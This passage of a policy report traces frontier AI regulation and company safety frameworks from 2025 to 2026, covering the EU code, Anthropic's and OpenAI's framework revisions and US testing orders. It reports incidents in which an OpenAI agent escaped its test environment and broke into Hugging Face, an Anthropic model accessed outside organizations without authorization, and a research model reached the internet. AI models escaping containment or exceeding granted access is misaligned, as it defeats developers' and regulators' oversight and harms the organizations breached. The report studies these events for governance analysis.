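| Forecasts | None | Estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Stricter |
| Outside evaluators | Some independent testing | Expected before release, unless the developer can justify an exception | Stricter |
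| Reporting to government | Companies share information as they choose | The full framework within five business days, and a report on each model by the time of release | Stricter |
| Publication | Companies publish their frameworks | Companies publish summaries "as necessary" | Looser |
| Protecting model weights | Companies protect unreleased weights | Required, except for models less capable than one that anyone can download | Mixed |

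The model report would give officials far more information than Biden's reporting rule would have. A developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which they would no longer be. It must hand over all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation so that officials can judge the results. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

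Under the EU's code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California gives developers 24 hours if lives are at risk, so the EU's code is slower in the worst cases, but it covers more kinds of harm.

The code leaves developers a good deal of discretion. They decide which risks are acceptable, and the word "appropriate" qualifies many of their duties. A developer acting in good faith can deliver its full model report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not prove compliance with the Act. Still, six months after Washington abandoned mandatory reporting, the experts asked for more on most subjects than companies had promised.

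### American objections

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticized the EU's laws on online content and data protection, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

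In April, according to Bloomberg, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several national governments to argue against adopting the draft code as it stood. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, also asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

The Commission did make some concessions in 2025. In the week of Vance's speech, it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that the reason was European competitiveness, not American pressure. She also said that the code would not add reporting duties beyond those in the Act. The code missed its legal deadline of 2 May by ten weeks.

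But the Commission refused the two-year pause. It published the code on 10 July, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned. Most of its concessions were outside the template, which has no rules on liability.

The threats continued as enforcement approached. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine against Google under a separate law on competition in digital markets. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against model developers still took effect on schedule a few days later.

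### Who signed

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Mistral. Some very small firms had left the list, but all the large American developers that signed in 2025 remained.

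Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose models CAISI evaluated, are not on the list of signatories either.

xAI's choice is revealing because it accepted the chapter closest to the template and rejected the rest. A company that wanted to resist European regulation on principle could have refused everything, as Meta did. But refusing gains a developer less than it might seem to, since the Act binds it anyway. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the code must show compliance by other means. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company agrees with the rules, and may only show that it found the code the easiest way to meet them.

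Some signatories were also slow to cooperate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an official complained in March 2026 that larger developers were hesitant to share information, even a mandatory summary of their training data. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, could not yet compel them to share it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

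Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including those that pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on model testing and other scientific work.

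Two weeks earlier, the Commission had adopted detailed rules for its own evaluations of models. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that officials may demand access to a model through its programming interface, source code or other technical means, and may appoint outside experts. The EU thus has the template's last element, a government body that tests models, and that body has a legal power that neither CAISI nor any American state has. But under the code, developers do the routine testing before release, and a model can go on sale without the AI Office's approval.

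The office is small for this work. Soares reported that it had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them working on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The experts who wrote the code had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Some reports give September instead, probably because officials confirmed the requests at a Commission briefing on 1 September, which is described in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

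The sources also differ over what the Commission asked. The regulatory news service MLex cited a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, likewise describes additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv's version is more plausible, because the experts had written the safety chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

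Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were about how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The code covers all three, so officials were using it as a checklist within weeks of gaining the power to do so.

Accidents that summer had made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and requested information from both about the incidents. In September a Commission spokesman had already warned that officials could restrict, withdraw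 or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the difficulty is whether it extends to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The rules are in force, but officials have so far used only their mildest powers, and as of early December 2026 the Commission appears not to have ordered any developer to change or withdraw a model.

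### Why the frontier rules held

EU lawmakers wanted to loosen parts of the AI Act, and in 2026 they amended it to delay the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. According to a European Commission summary, the proposal for the amendment would also give the AI Office central oversight of systems built on those models.

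Lawmakers' decision to leave the frontier duties unchanged when they amended the law is the best evidence against lock-in in the European record. Most of the difficulty of changing an EU law lies in reopening it, and they had already done that, so they could have weakened the duties with little extra effort. They most likely kept the duties because they still supported them, which suggests that they had independent reasons for them. The code is further evidence, since its drafters could have used the American retreat as an excuse to ask for less.

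Concern for reputation may also have helped keep the rules in place. Trump and Vance had attacked European rules so publicly that dropping them would have looked like surrender, so even a commissioner with private doubts might have kept them. That would be a switching cost, but it would come from Washington's opposition rather than from the template.

The compute threshold is a better candidate for lock-in. The code's drafters warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years, although the Act's extra duties were meant for only the most advanced. They urged the Commission to raise the figure, consider capabilities as well, or make it easier for developers to contest the presumption. The Commission can update the threshold without reopening the whole Act, so legal difficulty would be a weak justification for keeping a figure it agrees is outdated.

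Events explain AI policy less well in Europe than in Washington. In 2024, long before Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, EU lawmakers had set the date when enforcement would begin. Until then, officials depended on the companies' goodwill even for urgent matters. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, and quoted Virkkunen as saying that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. The incidents gave the AI Office an immediate reason to use powers it was about to receive anyway.

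## What AI developers kept and what they changed

AI developers are a better test of lock-in than the European Union, because for several months they could have dropped their safety frameworks without breaking any law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Before these rules applied, a company faced no legal penalty for dropping its framework, although it may have feared for its reputation.

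Three of the seven large American developers had published frameworks when Trump revoked Biden's order. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was three months old. OpenAI was using its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had promised frameworks in Seoul but not yet published any.

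Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published safety frameworks within three weeks of the order's revocation. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, and the other three had followed by 10 February, when the Paris summit opened. Google DeepMind issued a second version of its framework in the same period. The Seoul deadline is the obvious reason so many documents appeared in about a week, since nobody in Washington was asking for them.

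The deadline explains when the companies published better than why, because missing it carried no penalty. xAI published only a draft, took six months to finalize it instead of the planned three, and faced nothing worse than criticism. Complying was also easy, since each company chose its own risks and thresholds. The four companies probably published to avoid the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. That risk of embarrassment was a mild switching cost, but it came from a promise made at an international summit, not from Biden's order.

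### The frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI now has two documents, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and a newer *Frontier Governance Framework* written to meet legal requirements. For the other five companies, the table uses their 2025 frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so some of that wording may have changed.

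| Company and version | Published framework? | Risks covered | Promise to pause or withhold a model? | May it be relaxed if a rival moves first? | Outside review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes, since September 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Yes, for both training and deployment | Yes | Outside experts advise on assessments |
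| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated AI research | Only in certain competitive situations | The strictest safeguards depend on what rivals do | Required for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Yes | No explicit clause | Audits of test results on request |
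| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Yes, two | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; self-improvement; the legal document adds manipulation and loss of control | Yes, unless safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes, on conditions | Outside tests and advice where OpenAI thinks them appropriate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, since May 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Yes, until managers approve the safety case | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same | Outside experts may take part |
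| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, since February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Yes; it would stop development at the highest level of risk | No explicit clause, but it counts only dangers its model would "uniquely enable" | Outside experts help identify threats |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, in draft since February 2025 | Malicious use, including biological weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | No general promise | No explicit clause | Some sharing with outside parties |
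| Microsoft, February 2025 | Yes, since February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy | Yes, if it cannot reduce a risk enough | No explicit clause | Outside experts where appropriate |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Yes, since February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes, until safeguards are in place | No explicit clause | Some outside testing |

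No company on the list withdrew its framework. All the frameworks cover biological weapons and nearly all cover cyberattacks, two of the dangers that both Biden's order and Trump's Action Plan named. The companies differ much more over what they would do if a model proved dangerous and a competitor had one just like it.

Anthropic's safety policy had a clause about rivals before the revocation. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 the clause applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and many readers took the policy as a firm promise to stop.

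### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, before either SB 53 or the EU's code was final. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and stronger requirements for reducing them. It argued that as models became more capable, safety would depend more on having the right real-world safeguards. OpenAI presented the revision mainly as an improvement in method, but the announcement also contained a new clause about competitors.

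The second version replaced the old scale, which ran from low to critical, with two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a High model when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

This loosens the rule less than it may appear to, because the old version also allowed a dangerous model to be released if safeguards brought its score down. In both versions, the decision depends on how well the safeguards work. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, called the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) that a company uses internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards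 worked.

Two other changes were clearer concessions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, as one of its main categories. According to Fortune (2025), this made testing for the ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy optional rather than mandatory. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its new definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and pointed to OpenAI's earlier description of the critical level, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Mowshowitz accepted that society would have to deal with part of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI from testing for it.

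OpenAI's decision followed from its own choice to define severe harm by deaths and financial damage. That definition excludes political manipulation, whose effects are hard to count in those terms.

The other concession was a clause allowing OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

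The clause meant that the least careful developer could now affect how careful OpenAI had to be. Google DeepMind had added similar language two months earlier, and Anthropic's clause was older. By the spring of 2025, the three companies with the oldest frameworks had all made some of their safeguards conditional on what other developers did. They could do this by publishing a new version, because no law required them to keep their original promises.

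### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic changed its policy twice in 2025 without altering its main promise, which was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In March it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the threshold for automated research into two. In May it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), issued the same month, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the main biological danger came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model.

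The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now divided its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It kept ASL-3 protections in the first group. The second group included security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which the earlier policy had required for more capable models.

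Anthropic could still pause development in two situations. If it has a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. It has not promised to delay if some rivals are careless and close behind, which is the hardest case and perhaps the most likely.

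Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick biological tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. The company also found the later safeguards extremely hard to implement alone, and cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

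Anthropic's remaining reason was political. When it wrote the first policy in 2023, it hoped that dangerous new capabilities would prompt other companies and governments to act. It now wrote that the policy environment had instead shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". This is the clearest link between the federal retreat and a developer loosening its commitments. Anthropic did not mention the revoked order, which would never have required a pause. But it had made its strictest promises assuming that governments would eventually impose similar rules on everyone, and by 2026 it no longer expected that to happen soon.

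The argument is familiar in economics. A pause is worth more if others pause too, and a company that pauses alone loses money, influence and, in Anthropic's view, its ability to do safety research. In Arthur's terms, the promise had increasing returns, but too few others had adopted it. Anthropic dropped the promise while acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund also thought the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. They considered whether Anthropic should keep the promise and really stop, keep it and rely on the footnote about rivals, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

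They still had serious objections. They argued that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, because breaking such a promise would attract more attention than publishing a report that admits high risk. Other developers might also copy the loosening without adopting the new transparency measures. If Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, they argued, it should campaign harder for it. The company could also have made promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

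In return, Anthropic now publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months, which covers some models used only inside the company and explains why it decided to go ahead. It also publishes a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals with target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of these goals on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was for the system to at least match the combined efforts of outsiders paid to do the same work.

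Anthropic then made several revisions. In April 2026 it added that it might consider pausing even outside the situations it had listed, and described this as mostly a clarification. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group entitled to see fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

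The written policy is not a complete guide to Anthropic's behavior, though. Williams and Freund noted that the February rewrite had removed all references to cyberattacks, which the company had previously assessed without a formal threshold. Two months later, Anthropic held Mythos back from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, even though no threshold in the policy required it to. This is good evidence that the company was acting on its own judgment about the danger, although it may also have feared lawsuits, regulators or damage to its reputation if someone misused the model.

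### Separate documents for the regulators

By 2026 the law required practices that had been voluntary, and both companies responded by writing a second document. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In the policy, it gives "catastrophic risk" its own plain meaning, and it addresses SB 53's legal definition elsewhere.

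OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave "emerging legal requirements" as the reason and named SB 53 and the EU's code. It added that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's new document fits the laws closely. It uses SB 53's figures for catastrophic harm and the four categories of risk that every developer must assess under the EU's code. It sorts capabilities into three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In biology, for example, a model reaches the second tier if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat, and the third if it could help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous one.

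OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to document its reasoning as the EU's code requires. Some of this describes existing practice, since the company says it has already treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main category in April 2025, when it was free to do so. The EU's code then required signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and a year later an OpenAI document covered the risk again. The company was plainly reluctant. It gave manipulation no detailed tiers, called its approach "exploratory", and argued that monitoring a product after release would work better than testing a model beforehand.

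OpenAI's coverage of manipulation, a risk it had earlier chosen to drop, is the closest the developers' record comes to lock-in. But the EU, not the Biden administration, created the obligation, and OpenAI has kept its objections. It has also given manipulation much less attention than cyberattacks or biological weapons, which suggests that a law can more easily make a developer include a risk in its framework than take that risk seriously.

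Having two documents also makes the voluntary one easier to change. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the framework it publishes to meet the law, so companies have a reason to keep ambitious promises out of that framework. A company that puts those promises only in its voluntary policy can later weaken them without affecting its legal compliance.

### Late 2026

In the second half of 2026 both companies declared that they had met a major danger threshold, OpenAI for a particular model and Anthropic for the expected pace of its research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that finding and the attack on Hugging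 Face as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and increased its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing power and that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical, and the company required stronger safeguards before releasing it.

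OpenAI then began to extend its rules from releasing models to training them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, continues. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and said a framework to formalize the practice was in progress. This proposal went further than anything in the Biden order, which asked companies to report on training but not to justify it.

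OpenAI was in a second pause at the time. It had stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes the controls it has since put in place at each stage from research to release. The company appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

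Anthropic's threshold concerned the speed of its own research. Under version 3.4, the company considers the threshold crossed if AI systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI probably accounts for a doubling in the rate of progress. Progress has doubled when one year brings as much improvement as two normal years. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, models improve by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled rate would improve them by a factor of 9² = 81 in one year.

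In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but only offset a decline in its other sources, leaving the overall rate constant. This is sensible because the threshold is intended to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, but the change made it harder to cross shortly before the company had to report on it.

Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's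 private figures. In the example above, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with the 81-fold improvement needed. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

This is more outside scrutiny than any developer promised in January 2025, but the public can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

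The final step came in documents for investors, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it warned that it might soon meet the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported that the company was considering a change to its policy to keep humans in control of frontier development. On 10 November, Zinner reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though it was uncertain.

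Anthropic could continue after meeting the threshold, which triggers plans for ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, and systematic checks on whether the models behave as intended. The company must also get an outside review if it covers such a model in a heavily redacted Risk Report. Under the policy in force in January 2025, it would first have had to show that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic has since redefined the threshold several times, so the two policies might not have produced the same finding, but the promise it dropped in February would probably have mattered by November.

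For the next stage, Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will also propose policies on how fast AI development should go. After reading the first version of the investor documents, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected Anthropic to go ahead with the evaluators but not to slow down alone, and thought the company was playing down how much it would pay for safety.

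### Why the form lasted

Developers still publish safety frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted one after Anthropic did. But the promise to stop, which companies made in Seoul in fairly absolute terms, has weakened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added conditions about rivals in 2025, and Anthropic removed its general commitment a year later. Over the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI began to disclose more about their decisions, and Anthropic gave outsiders more access. Knowing only that a company has a framework therefore tells a reader little about what the company would do with a dangerous model.

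Companies gave several reasons for keeping the documents, none of which depends on Biden's order. Anthropic said its policy had forced it to develop better safeguards, such as those that block biological weapons content. It had also hoped that other companies and legislators would copy the policy, and was pleased that they had. Since 2026, OpenAI has cited the law as the reason for its newer document and its own approach to severe risks as the reason for the older one. Anthropic did not mention customer demand when it explained its rewrite.

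Such statements are biased evidence, because no company would announce that it was keeping a safety policy for appearances. Companies' treatment of the promises they were free to change is more informative. They kept the parts that were useful or easy to keep, and rewrote the parts that might have forced them to fall behind. Anthropic lost some trust by doing so and went ahead anyway. Before 2026, then, the consequences of departing from a commitment were too minor to protect the one that mattered most.

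Looser wording has not always led to looser conduct. With the pauses at OpenAI and the restrictions on Mythos, both companies held models back while their written promises to do so were becoming more conditional. Each time they were responding to a specific danger, which fits the explanation based on events better than lock-in.

European and state law now impose the binding requirements on companies. Anthropic has signed the EU's code, which still requires a developer not to proceed if it can't keep a model's risks acceptable. Anthropic therefore remains committed in Europe to something close to the promise it dropped from its own policy, and it can't change the European commitment by publishing a new version.

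## The federal return to frontier model testing in 2026

While the states and the European Union were turning developers' promises into legal duties, the Trump administration was expanding a voluntary testing program inherited from Biden. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 had made the subject urgent. Between May and September, the administration signed agreements with three more developers, issued an executive order on early access to powerful models, completed a testing framework that it kept private, and persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. None of these steps placed a new legal duty on developers.

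### Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements allow government staff to evaluate models before and after public release and to research their capabilities and security. Developers may also provide versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. A model with its safeguards in place will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it mostly measures how well it refuses. Testing a version without them can show what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the weights.

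MeriTalk reported that CAISI built the new agreements on those that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024. Its announced agreements now covered five developers, though not Meta or Amazon. Chris Fall, CAISI's new director, said the new agreements would help CAISI "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment".

The May agreements extended an existing policy to more companies. The Action Plan of July 2025 had already made CAISI responsible for leading evaluations of frontier models in partnership with their developers, and two such partnerships were under way. Axios described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's policy of rapid innovation without guardrails, and the tone had certainly changed.

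### The order that Trump withdrew

The White House next tried to set the terms of early access in an executive order, but press reports left it unclear whether access would be compulsory. E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reports that earlier in May the administration had floated a mandatory federal review of advanced models before release, then distanced itself from the idea. People familiar with the latest draft told E&E that it asked developers to submit models voluntarily, so talk of a compulsory scheme fitted the earlier proposal rather than the order Trump was about to sign.

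Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft order in full. The order would have required agencies to design "a voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Another clause stated that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

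Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former AI and crypto adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Gizmodo, citing Politico, says they spoke the night before, and mentions reports that Trump canceled because the companies' chief executives could not attend.

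Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. Trump repeated the point about China to reporters. He also called the order a "blocker". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* points out that this description did not match the order's text, which required no company to submit anything.

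Sacks's worry about where a voluntary program might lead was more reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted the order to go ahead, but they accepted that such a program can become a model for a compulsory one, and that companies taking part would release their models later than those that stayed out. They also questioned whether CAISI had the resources to review everything developers might send. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who had noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models on hand at any one time if every review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30 days.

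Other Trump allies wanted more oversight. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Inside the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks seriously and supported the order.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the signing that it was not immediately clear how much had changed.

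The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), matches the draft almost word for word. The White House cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal role in the consultations, but left the voluntary framework and the clause against licensing unchanged. Sacks may have feared that the program would become mandatory, but the new text added no safeguard against that.

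Most of the order concerns the government's own defenses. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian computer networks, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3, on frontier models, has the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends military networks, lead the work with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is building passes that threshold. If it does, the developer may let the government examine it,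 and the two can choose "trusted partners" to receive it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals could exploit them.

Under the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and public release comes later still. Many accounts misplace this period. Fortune wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month before their public release, and King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* gives the same timing.

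The difference could be large. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then let trusted partners work with the model for six weeks, the government would first see the model 72 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only a week, and the order sets no minimum length for the partners' stage. It also leaves open what happens if a developer skips that stage and releases a model straight to the public.

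In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to work with industry on securing AI technology, including through joint testing. Some of the agencies examining the models were therefore also becoming customers for them.

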